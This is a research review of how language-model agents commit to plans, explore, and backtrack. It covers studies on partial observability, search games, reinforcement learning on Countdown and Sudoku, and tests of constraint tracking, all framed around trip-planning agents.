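An agent may have to start planning before it has all the prices. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (October 2026) tested how far models should commit to a plan when information is missing. In their main task, the agent knows which room of a nine-room building holds a coin, but it can't see how the rooms connect until it moves around.

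One prompt told the model to use only connections it had seen and to plan only as far as they allowed. Another told it to guess the missing connections and plan all the way to the coin. A third also gave it statistics to guide its guesses, such as that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases. The table shows averages over 100 problems and three models, including Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, for the test version in which the model wrote the plan itself.

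| Instruction | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Use only observed connections | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Guess the rest | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Guess the rest, using statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The models solved nearly every problem in all three cases. Guessing without statistics saved few calls and caused many more failures. With statistics, guessing saved about 40% of the calls but still caused more failures than the cautious approach.

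The experiment shows that a prompt can change how often a model's plans rely on connections it hasn't seen. More than half of the plans did so when the prompt told the model to guess, compared with almost none when it told the model to be cautious. Because the prompts told the models which strategy to follow, the results don't show which one they would choose by themselves.

Huang and colleagues also had the models write a formal description of the building for a solver. The models often entered likely connections as if they were certain, and the researchers conclude that models treat such statistics nearly as facts. The format may be partly responsible, because the description either includes a connection or leaves it out, and can't record a probability of 86%. However, the format can't explain why Gemini sometimes put a likely connection back after finding that it didn't exist.

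The cautious strategy might not stop an agent from committing early when it plans a trip. Once the agent has looked up flight A, it knows the price, so it could book the flight before checking any hotels and still obey the instruction to use only known facts. A wrong move in the coin task does little harm because the agent stays where it was and can try again, but an agent buying a non-refundable ticket needs to find out more before it acts.

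In Yan and colleagues' test on TravelPlanner, an agent produced 129 correct plans out of 180 when it started drafting before all the search results had arrived, and 124 when it waited for them. Starting early probably did no harm because the agent could revise its draft and a conventional program chose the flights, rooms and meals. Early commitment should matter more when an agent can't revise its choices or has to make them all itself.

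### Stopping the search too soon

Agents can also settle on an option because they stop looking for others. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three search games. Each game limits the number of queries and includes traps, which are mediocre solutions that are easy to find early.

- In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has several low peaks and one tall, narrow one.
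- In TreeSearch, it explores branching paths. Some start with high rewards that soon stop growing, and others start low but end much higher.
- In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 variables to true or false and learns only how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met.

The researchers compared the models with programs a few lines long. One of them, HillSearch, spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point it has found. The table shows average scores with 48 queries, and the best possible score is 1. In the third column of scores, GPT-5 played four separate games with 12 queries each and kept the best result.

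| Game | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | GPT-5, four short games | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| TreeSearch | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MaxSatSearch | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The TreeSearch result is the most informative. Splitting the queries across shorter games can't help an ideal player, because a single long game could include all the same queries. GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.94 with the split, so it must have been using the long game badly. In its failed games, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the path it had chosen to the end, however poor the rewards were. Starting again without the earlier moves in context gives a model more chances to enter a good path.

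JafariRaviz and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort, so these scores may understate what it can do. But more reasoning didn't reliably help the smaller GPT-5 mini, which scored 0.54 on TreeSearch with medium effort and 0.64 with minimal effort.

MaxSatSearch comes closest to requiring joint choice. One condition counts for 80 of the 120 points, and it holds only if four variables all have the right values. The other conditions don't involve these variables, so getting two or three of them right earns nothing. A random guess gets all four right one time in 16, but Qwen2.5-7B mostly changed only a few variables between guesses. A traveller has the same difficulty if the only better trip requires changing both the flight and the hotel, and changing either one alone makes the trip worse. GPT-5 did much better. It must have met the large condition in at least two-thirds of its games,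 because a game that misses it can't score above 0.33.

Replacing the history with regular summaries also helped Qwen2.5-7B. With the best number of summaries for each game, its score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch. The summaries added no new facts, but they highlighted parts of the search that the model had neglected, and the HillSearch summary included a question about whether the model was stuck near a low peak. The way an agent receives its history therefore affects how widely it searches, but the experiment doesn't show whether the shorter context or the added guidance made the difference.

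### People also judge linked choices separately

Economists call the tendency to judge linked choices one at a time *narrow bracketing*. Read, Loewenstein and Rabin described it in *Choice Bracketing* (1999). A well-known example, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, asks people to make two decisions:

1. Gain $240 for certain, or take a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
2. Lose $750 for certain, or take a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

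Many people take the certain gain in the first decision and the gamble in the second, which together give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected, combined, give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the test with real money in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), 28% of participants chose the worse pair. They estimated that 89% of people bracket narrowly.

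Presentation makes a large difference. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the two pairs with the amounts already added up, everyone chose the better one. Researchers have yet to make a comparison like this with travel tools. The gambles are only partly like the trip, though, because neither gamble uses up money needed for the other. People who choose the worse pair misjudge the combined result, but they don't run out of options.

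Language models are trained on text written by people, so they could have picked up the same habit, but none of the experiments described above tests this. Researchers could test it by giving a model both presentations and checking whether its choices change. They would need to use new amounts and wording, since the original problem and its answer may be in the model's training data.

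## Does reinforcement learning teach models to backtrack?

An agent that starts with the wrong flight can still save the plan if it notices the problem and backtracks to change the flight. Models can do this when shown examples of backtracking, as in the Game of 24. Reinforcement learning usually provides no such examples and rewards only the final answer. Thinking made most shopping agents better at using coupons, possibly because they had learned to backtrack. Researchers disagree about whether rewarding final answers creates the ability to backtrack or only makes models use it more.

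### What backtracking looks like

Most of the experiments use Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. The player has to use each number once. To reach 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22, a model might write:

1. 22 − 11 = 11, which leaves 96, 78 and 11.
2. 96 − 78 = 18, which leaves 18 and 11.
3. 18 − 11 = 7 and 18 + 11 = 29. Multiplying or dividing doesn't give 16 either.
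4. Back to the start: 22 ÷ 11 = 2, which leaves 96, 78 and 2.
5. 96 − 78 = 18, which leaves 18 and 2.
6. 18 − 2 = 16.

The model reaches a dead end at step 3 and backtracks at step 4. The failed steps stay in the text, but the model continues from the original numbers. It has to undo step 1 because the numbers left after that step, 96, 78 and 11, can't be combined to make 16. Similarly, a traveller who must stay near the museum can't fix the plan by changing the hotel.

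Researchers often measure backtracking by counting phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", but a model can write "wait" and then repeat the same step. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses such a count and describes it as a surface measure, not a count of real revisions.

### How a reward for the answer can increase backtracking

Suppose a model backtracks in 10% of its attempts, and solves 40% of puzzles when it backtracks but only 10% when it doesn't. In 1,000 attempts, it gets 40 correct answers with backtracking and 90 without, so backtracking appears in 10% of all attempts but in 31% of the correct ones (40 of 130). If each round of training makes the model's attempts resemble the correct ones from the round before, the model will backtrack in 31% of attempts in the next round, then 64%, then 88%, even though the reward doesn't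 measure backtracking.

Real training methods change the model more gradually. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. Training makes the text of attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the text of the others less likely. This reinforces the whole of a successful attempt, including its dead ends.

Reinforcement learning can fail to teach backtracking in several ways. If the model never backtracks, there is no backtracking to reinforce. If every attempt fails, all get the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. If the model usually goes back to the wrong step, backtracking won't raise its success rate. The model can also earn the same reward by learning to make better first choices, and may then backtrack less.

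Wei and Kim (2026) prove in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* that a reward for reaching the goal can teach backtracking in a simple case. They extend Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle of branching paths. Each branch has *K* stages, each with *L* parallel links. The model doesn't know which branch is right, so it often has to walk back from the end of a wrong one.

A model trained only on perfect paths has not learned to backtrack. When it has to go back, it picks links at random, and most of the links at each stage lead forward again. With *W* branches of *K* stages and *L* links per stage, the number of steps it needs grows in proportion to *W* × *L*ᴷ. After reinforcement learning, the number grows in proportion to *W* × *K*. For three branches of ten stages with five links per stage, the first expression is about 29 million and the second is 30.

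The reward in this proof penalises each step, so training favours attempts that go straight back. But Wei and Kim's model is a simple table of probabilities that already turns back at random before training. The proof therefore shows how rewards can strengthen backtracking, but not how a model starts doing it.

### Copying a search, then improving it

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) taught a model to backtrack by training it to imitate a search program. They trained the model, which had 250 million parameters, on written records of the program's searches for solutions to 500,000 Countdown puzzles, including the dead ends. Only 57% of these searches found a solution. The model still solved 51.27% of new puzzles, compared with 25.73% for a model trained on a perfect solution to every training puzzle.

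Two kinds of further training on correct answers added only about 5 or 6 percentage points, so most of the gain came from imitation. But the improved models solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the original search programs could solve.

The comparison gave the searching model an advantage, because it could try many combinations in one answer while the other model gave a single solution. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with equal computing power. The model trained on perfect solutions made many separate attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right. This model did better on Countdown, but the backtracking model did better on Sudoku.

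Puzzle length is part of the explanation. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three steps, while the hard Sudokus had about 60 empty cells. Restarting a long puzzle discards the correct steps along with the wrong one. On Countdown, the backtracking model had also copied the inefficiencies of the search program it learned from.

Qin and colleagues then used GRPO to train both Countdown models on the puzzles they had already seen. The backtracking model's search improved and became less like that of the program it had learned from. It solved nearly 70% of puzzles, while the program solved only 57%. The other model got better at first attempts and solved just over 40% of puzzles that way, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them hardly helped.

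### Why some models improve and others stall

The effect of the reward also depends on what a model does before training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning method. Both did badly at first, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60%, while Llama-3.2-3B reached about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked much more often than Llama.

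To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on 1,000 examples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet backtracking in Countdown. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did at least as well as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed backtracking. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless text left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't help.

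Some of the examples also showed other habits, such as working backwards from the target. When the examples combined all of these habits, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and checking but reduced the others. We would expect this if training favours whatever appears most often in successful attempts. Late in training, Qwen also stopped commenting on its failed calculations and just tried one calculation after another, so a count of phrases such as "wait" would have missed that it was still searching.

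### How much backtracking the examples should contain

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of backtracks in each training example, then applied reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D, a puzzle in which the model must work out a rule that transforms a row of numbers. The table shows the percentage of puzzles Qwen2.5-7B solved after both stages of training.

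| Backtracks per example | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1 | 38.6 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 59.4 | 20.8 |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 89.3 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 91.4 | 31.4 | 28.0 |

Backtracking examples helped most on Sudoku, which requires the longest search, and not at all on Arc-1D. One backtrack per example was also best on Countdown for the three other models tested. The best number of backtracks for Sudoku is less certain. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 14.4%, 0%, 28.9% and 0% in the four conditions, which suggests that the training was unstable.

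Cai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards alone, without examples. On Sudoku, the model never earned more than 0.1 points out of 1, the reward for putting an answer in the right format. On Countdown, it improved from 0.4% to 47.9% and did backtrack, but it often restarted the whole calculation instead of finding the mistake. On most of the eight puzzle types tested, the trained models worked straight through without backtracking. Rewards for correct answers can therefore improve a model greatly without teaching it to backtrack.

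### Backtracking more often and backtracking well

A model may backtrack often and still do it badly. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld without reinforcement learning. The model explored different moves while a program checked them, and the researchers turned the failures into examples of going back to an earlier step.

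The trained model solved 50.4% of the tasks, compared with 29.4% for a model trained only on correct plans. (The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 13 percentage points instead of 21.) Only 14.4% of the trained model's backtracks were perfect, meaning they returned to the last step before the first mistake, as step 4 of the Countdown example does.

Backtracking directly explains little of the improvement. In 25.2% of the tasks, the trained model succeeded and the other model failed. The trained model backtracked in about 11% of these, or less than 3% of all tasks, and solved the rest without going back. Learning from failures, or just having more examples, seems mainly to have improved its first choices. Before any training, Qwen3-4B backtracked about 114 times per task and solved no tasks.

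Backtracking probably mattered more in the researchers' maze-like task, where the model is given only its next possible moves and can't identify dead ends in advance. The same method raised a smaller model's success rate on this task to 76.5%, compared with 3.8% for training on correct paths alone, and 47.7% of backtracks were perfect.

Being able to backtrack can make results worse. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), GPT-OSS 120B finished more spatial puzzles when it could backtrack, but solved fewer of them correctly. The models that backtracked most were the least accurate.

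A better test is to put a model in a dead end and see whether it turns back. *BODHI* (2026) did this at about 2,500 points where going back was the only way to reach the goal. Qwen3-8B had a 15.4% probability of going back after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.7% for a version trained by imitating another model's answers. For SmolLM3-3B, the probabilities were 16.9% and 6.5%. Reinforcement learning made going back more likely, but both models still usually chose a different move.

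Training can also change when a model backtracks without changing how often. On quantum field theory problems, a model backtracked about 24 times per attempt both before and after reinforcement learning, but in its correct attempts the number rose from 12.9 to 20.6. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) concludes that the model had shifted its backtracking towards problems it could solve. The number may also have risen because the trained model solved harder problems, which take more backtracking.

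### A new skill or an old one used more often?

Some researchers think models can already backtrack before reinforcement learning, and that rewards only make them do so more often. Others think this training can create strategies the models didn't have before.

The difference between Qwen and Llama supports the first view, since the same rewards had much less effect on the model that rarely backtracked. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly proposes, from controlled experiments, that training selects strategies that suit the training problems, and that backtracking becomes more common if it is one of them.

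Repeated sampling also suggests that the base model can already produce many solutions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. But a model that needs dozens of attempts isn't much use to someone who asks once, and some of those answers could have been lucky.

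A more detailed comparison partly supports both sides. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied Qwen3-4B on 120 competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and its use of "wait" from 0.3 to 5.7 times per answer. They then let the base model write the answers, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

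The base model could therefore do most of the reasoning once it had help with a few decisions, but it didn't make those decisions itself. Inserting words such as "wait" by fixed rules didn't produce the same benefit, so training seems to have taught the model which step to take at important points, not just to use certain words more often. Some of those points had little to do with backtracking, since making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement.

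The best evidence for new strategies comes from Countdown models that learned from search programs and then improved on them. After further training, the Stream of Search models solved a few puzzles that none of those programs could, and the backtracking model of Qin and colleagues solved more puzzles than its program did. These models may have found new ways to search, or combined familiar ones more effectively. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, though learning the answer format brought a much larger improvement.

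The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers the question unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning mostly improves a model's choices on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems slightly harder than those.

For backtracking, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens an existing habit. It worked well for a model that already backtracked and much less well for one that rarely did, and on Sudoku it didn't help until the model had seen examples. But these models were small, and the finding may not hold for the largest reasoning models, which companies train for much longer.

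### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Training on one puzzle helped models little with others. After Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with rewards alone, it still solved no Sudokus, and its score on Zebra puzzles fell from 25.4% to 14.3%. In a Zebra puzzle, the solver works out from clues, for example, which person owns which pet. Of the puzzles tested, Zebra puzzles and Sudoku are most like planning a trip, because each choice restricts the others.

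Some training improved performance on a different task, but not in a way that suggests the models learned to backtrack. Training on statements about each other's truth raised the Zebra score to 35.2%, compared with only 26.5% after training on Zebra puzzles themselves.

Training on examples that include backtracking may transfer to new kinds of problems more easily than the backtracking skill itself. Cai and colleagues trained a very small model on mathematics problems, and it scored 25.74% when its examples included one backtrack and 20.78% when they included none. But they trained and tested it on the same kind of problem, so this doesn't show that backtracking learned on puzzles helps with mathematics. None of these studies trained a model on puzzles and then tested it on trips or shopping baskets with a shared budget.

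### Rewarding whole travel plans

Developers can also train a model directly on planning and reward only plans that are completely right. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CARL* with Qwen3-8B on TravelPlanner, training on 45 requests and testing on 180. The model received the travel information with each request, so it didn't have to search for it.

They also tested adding a reward for plans that depend on the constraints. To calculate it, a program compares the probabilities the model gives its plan with and without the constraints in the request. The more the probabilities differ, the higher the reward. This addresses the weak influence of constraints that Xie and colleagues found. But a plan can depend heavily on the budget yet exceed it, so training still needs the reward for a correct plan.

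The table shows the percentage of plans that met each standard.

| Training | All commonsense rules | All the user's hard constraints | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 27.8 | 2.2 |
| Reward for a correct plan | 74.4 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| Both rewards | 81.7 | 59.4 | 56.1 |

Rewarding whole plans improved scores on this benchmark, but mostly because the plans followed commonsense rules more often, such as not repeating a restaurant. The share of plans that met all the user's hard constraints, including the budget, rose much less. These scores also don't show whether the model learned to backtrack. It could have learned to compare combinations, or just to choose cheaper options and avoid common mistakes.

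The starting model mattered here too. With the same two rewards, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose only from 0% to 11.7%. A likely reason is that a model can't learn from a reward for fully correct plans until it produces one. Qi and colleagues had each model make eight attempts per request. If each attempt had a 2.2% chance of success, as Qwen3-8B's did at the start, about one request in six would produce at least one correct plan. The Llama model started at 0%, so it would probably have had far fewer correct plans to learn from.

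More detailed feedback sometimes helps in such cases. Astorga and colleagues rewarded each step, which helped on only one of their two tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' agents improved on TravelPlanner by comparing alternative actions. Comparing actions teaches a model to choose better at each step, so it may reduce the need to backtrack instead of teaching the model how to do it.

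## Does backtracking still work on large problems with many dependencies?

Researchers mostly use small puzzles to train models to backtrack, so a model that goes back has little to undo. In a plan for a long trip, changing the flight may also mean changing the airport transfer, the museum slot and the dinner booking, and the planner has to track which of these are still valid.

### What correct backtracking requires

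Suppose a planner has to colour four nodes so that linked nodes get different colours.

| Node | Possible colours | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| A | red, blue | B, C, D |
| B | green, blue | A |
| C | red, green | A, D |
| D | red, green | A, C |

The planner starts by making A red and B green. C must then be green, because its link to A rules out red. That leaves no colour for D, since A rules out red and C rules out green.

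To recover, the planner has to keep track of which options remain. A and B could each be blue instead, but C has no alternative while A is red. If the planner loses track of blue as an option for A, it will wrongly conclude that the graph has no valid colouring.

The planner should also work out which choice caused the dead end. B has no link to C or D, so changing B doesn't help, and the planner has to change A. Misidentifying the cause slows the search but need not prevent a solution. Standard backtracking undoes the latest choice first, and *G-RRM* (2026) notes that it still finds a solution if one exists, because it eventually covers every possibility. But if ten nodes like B came between A and C, each with two possible colours, the search could reach the same dead end 1,024 times before it changed A.

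When the planner changes A to blue, it has to restore the earlier state exactly, so that C and D can be red again. If it has already made B blue, it has to change that too, because A and B would clash. A planner that still treats red as impossible for C and D will have only green left for both, and will give up because linked nodes can't share it. With the state restored, the planner can make B green, C red and D green.

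Finally, the planner has to record that red fails for A, or it may return to red later and repeat the whole search. The planner can also go back too far. Beresnev and colleagues grade a backtrack as "correct" rather than "perfect" if it returns to a sound step but discards other sound steps.

A solver keeps the current state in memory and updates it after every step. A language model that reasons in text has to work out that state from a record that still contains every abandoned value.

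### Losing track of a Sudoku

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes how two versions of Qwen3-4B handled a Sudoku with 45 empty cells. The version without thinking filled 12 cells, then put a duplicate digit in a row and continued without correcting it. The thinking version filled 28 cells before it reached one that, by its reasoning, could hold either 1 or 5. It tried both and chose 1.

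Several placements later, the model found two 1s in the same row and tried to backtrack, but it could no longer distinguish the digits it had confirmed from those it had only assumed. It couldn't identify the last certain point to restart from, so it continued with a guess. Its final grid broke three rules, compared with eight for the version without thinking.

This is a single case, and the first error came before any backtracking. The puzzle already had a 1 in that row, so 1 was never possible for the cell. The model did fail to restore an earlier state, but it would not have needed to if it had checked the row more carefully. BeyondBench's other case studies should also be read with caution, since one marks a ten-queens solution as correct although the queens at row 1, column 1 and row 9, column 9 attack each other diagonally.

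Srivastava and colleagues found that, in 500 failed attempts by reasoning models, 12.4% of the attempted corrections succeeded and the rest introduced new errors. The sample excludes every attempt in which a correction led to the right answer, so it understates how often corrections work.

*AdaC-GRPO* (2026) describes a similar Sudoku attempt by a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model kept reasoning from a row with two 9s, wrote that it would go back to step 19, and later started over. It then approved a final grid with two 2s in one column. The paper recommends keeping a separate copy of the grid, checking it after each placement, and restoring a saved version when the model backtracks, instead of relying on the model to correct its text.

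Problem size alone doesn't explain when models fail. On BeyondBench, models typically solved 80% to 90% of 4×4 Sudokus but less than 10% of 9×9 ones. On graph colouring, GPT-OSS's success rate fell only from 100% to 77% as the graphs grew from 12 to 40 nodes. A large graph with few links or many available colours may have many solutions and need little backtracking, whereas a Sudoku has only one solution.

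### Searches that skip branches

A search can also fail because it skips possibilities. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) argues that reasoning models don't search systematically, and that tests on small problems can hide this.

They imagine a search through a tree of two-way decisions, *d* levels deep, with *m* solutions at the bottom. If *q* is the chance that the model doesn't skip a branch it needs at a given decision, it finds at least one solution with probability

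1 − (1 − *q*ᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ.

The table shows the result for a model that skips a needed branch 5% of the time (*q* = 0.95).

| Decisions | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 57% |

With ten solutions, the model looks almost perfect at 10 and 20 decisions, although it searches no more carefully than it does at 50. A benchmark of small problems with many solutions would therefore miss the weakness. The formula overestimates success because it treats the solutions as independent. If several solutions share an early branch and the model skips that branch, it misses them all.

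Lu and colleagues asked six language models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. The models found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and the share fell faster for smaller models. This tests systematic search more strictly than most planning tasks would, because a planner usually needs only one good plan.

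Their examples include several violations of the requirements above. In the Game of 24, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19, before it found a solution. QwQ-32B alternated between the same two ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. In other tasks, models returned to the wrong decision point or used values that an earlier step had already changed. These examples don't show how often such errors happen.

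### Misreading the problem

Even a perfect search gives the wrong answer if the model gets the constraints wrong. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) asked reasoning models to colour 500 eight-node graphs with four colours. Most errors were colourable graphs that the models called uncolourable. The models' reasoning and explanations showed that they often relied on links that weren't in the prompt, even though such errors look like the result of an incomplete search.

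In the four-node example, inventing links from B to C and from B to D would cause this error. With A blue, B has to be green, so C and D both have to be red, which is not allowed because they are linked. A model that searched every branch of this altered graph would correctly find no colouring.

Heyman and Zylberberg counted how many of the wrong "uncolourable" answers would have been right if the invented links had existed. The count was 33 of 39 for DeepSeek-R1 when the prompt used mathematical wording, and 15 of 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the prompt described friends choosing shirts. For Grok 3 Mini at low effort, it was only 17 of 143 with the mathematical wording, so most of those errors have some other explanation.

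The invented links usually joined the last nodes in the numbering. The real links were random, so nothing in the puzzle's structure favoured those nodes, which suggests that the models had trouble keeping track of the input. The researchers had earlier argued that reasoning models were weakest at exploring possibilities, because errors rose with a measure of how hard it was to narrow down a solution. After follow-up tests, they doubted that this relationship was causal.

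Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, found a similar weakness in problems that need no search. They gave models a list of one-way links between numbered nodes and asked for a path from a start node to a goal node. They varied the number of branches at the start and the *lookahead*, which is the number of steps a search must take before the right branch is clear.

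Accuracy dropped abruptly as the lookahead grew, and the drop came at shorter lookaheads when there were more branches. With a lookahead of 300 or 512, o3 solved 10% of problems with two branches and none with four or more. The models did better on simple chains, where every node leads to just one other, but they still failed once the chains were long enough, so backtracking was not their only difficulty.

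DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their length limits, and they tended to write less as the problems became harder, so running out of tokens doesn't explain the failures. But all the models were nearly perfect when the list gave the nodes of a chain in the order of the path. This suggests that they had trouble finding the next link in a long, shuffled list.

R1's reasoning supports this explanation. Of 20 cases where R1 wrongly answered that no path existed, it missed a necessary link partway along the path in 15 and a starting branch in 5. Of 20 cases where it gave a wrong path, it included a link that didn't exist in 16. After its first mistake, it often continued correctly from the wrong node.

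Search may still add to the difficulty, since the models did better on chains than on graphs with two branches. But adding branches of the same length also makes the list of links longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. When an agent fails to plan a trip correctly, both studies suggest checking whether it copied the prices and opening hours correctly before attributing the failure to backtracking.

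### Models from late 2026

The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the limits they reached are out of date. The best recent comparison is in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026), which tested frontier models on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of puzzles that require long chains of deduction. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each attempted 200 puzzles and solved none. In October, three newer models each attempted 50 puzzles.

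| Model | Solved | Puzzles with no answer | Share solved when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 6 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 14 | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 11 | 56% |

Davis and colleagues give the reasoning effort and time limits only for October, so different settings may explain part of the improvement. Many of the remaining failures don't show that a model reasoned badly. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the limit of 100,000 tokens on 14 puzzles, and technical errors ended some attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But twelve of Sol's wrong answers broke a row, column or box constraint, as did four of Astra's and three of Claude's.

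The same models had little trouble with smaller puzzles. On a Sudoku variant with hexagonal blocks and at most 60 cells, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved all 50 puzzles and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 48. A simple solver has to guess at least once on every puzzle, with a median of three guesses. The models may have deduced what the simple solver had to guess, so the scores don't prove that they backtracked, but a few layers of dependent choices are no longer an obstacle.

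Davis and colleagues built a network with only 800,000 parameters that solved 99.999% of the 422,786 test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. The network keeps a grid of the digits still possible in each cell, removes those it classifies as impossible, and guesses when it gets stuck. When it detects a contradiction, it starts again from the original puzzle, so it never has to reconstruct a half-finished grid.

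Language models may also do better when the state is stored outside the model. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) compared two ways of solving logic puzzles. Models either gave all their moves in one answer or made moves on a board kept by a program, which could report which rule they had broken and where. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort solved 20.2% in one answer and 56.0% with the board. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking on improved less, from 28.6% to 33.3%.

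The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the stored board, because the models also received feedback and could keep trying. Technical failures also ended roughly a third of GPT-5.2's attempts in both settings. Half of all attempts with a board took more than 29 turns, and the longest took 1,221 turns and 14.3 hours. Models can therefore keep searching for a long time, though not necessarily successfully.

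AI systems also proved long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on how many dependent steps they can handle. The 2025 results had suggested such a limit. When Rameshkumar and colleagues asked models for the next step of a simple logical proof, accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. About half of the proofs in a large collection of real mathematics are longer than 16 lines.

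Success at finding proofs doesn't show that a model can backtrack reliably within one answer. A finished proof leaves out the failed attempts. A system can find one by starting over many times, keeping the intermediate results it has proved, and having a program check each step. None of this requires the model to restore an earlier state from its own text. The proofs are strong evidence of what a long search built around a model can achieve, but much weaker evidence of how well an agent will handle changing a flight halfway through writing an itinerary.

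### What written reasoning can reveal

Many of these studies rely on the text a model writes before it answers. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, turned such texts into graphs. They used a language model to divide the reasoning into steps and to decide whether each step supported, contradicted or was unrelated to each later one. They then measured the branching ratio, the share of steps that connected to more than one later step.

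Models with a higher branching ratio were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.67 (1 would be a perfect match). This is weaker evidence than it seems that considering more alternatives helps. The correlation can be reproduced from just nine averages, one for each combination of three open models and three kinds of prompt. Changing the prompt changed both accuracy and branching, so one need not have caused the other. For example, Qwen3-32B answered 56.2% of questions correctly with a branching ratio of 0.84 when the prompt contained no worked examples, and 50.1% with a ratio of 0.28 when it contained long ones.

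Branching in this sense also doesn't require trying alternatives. If a model works out a hotel's price and uses it in two later sums, that step counts as branching even if the model never considers another hotel. And the questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems that generally don't require a search through combinations.

A model can also backtrack without writing anything down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons through repeated internal steps instead of text. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps in a row, then switched to another for at least three. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, and accuracy was higher when the model switched. This model works differently from ordinary language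 models, so the percentage doesn't apply to them.

Ordinary frontier models now also solve more problems without visible reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task they can complete this way, using problems that include full 9×9 Sudokus. Some companies also hide part or all of their models' reasoning, so researchers may see only a short explanation written after the model has chosen its answer. An agent that names a flight and a hotel without mentioning alternatives may still have compared several combinations. A better test than reading its text is to change the price of a hotel it didn't choose, so that a different combination becomes best, and see whether the agent changes the flight as well as the hotel.

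## Can a budget be divided in advance so that separate choices fit together?

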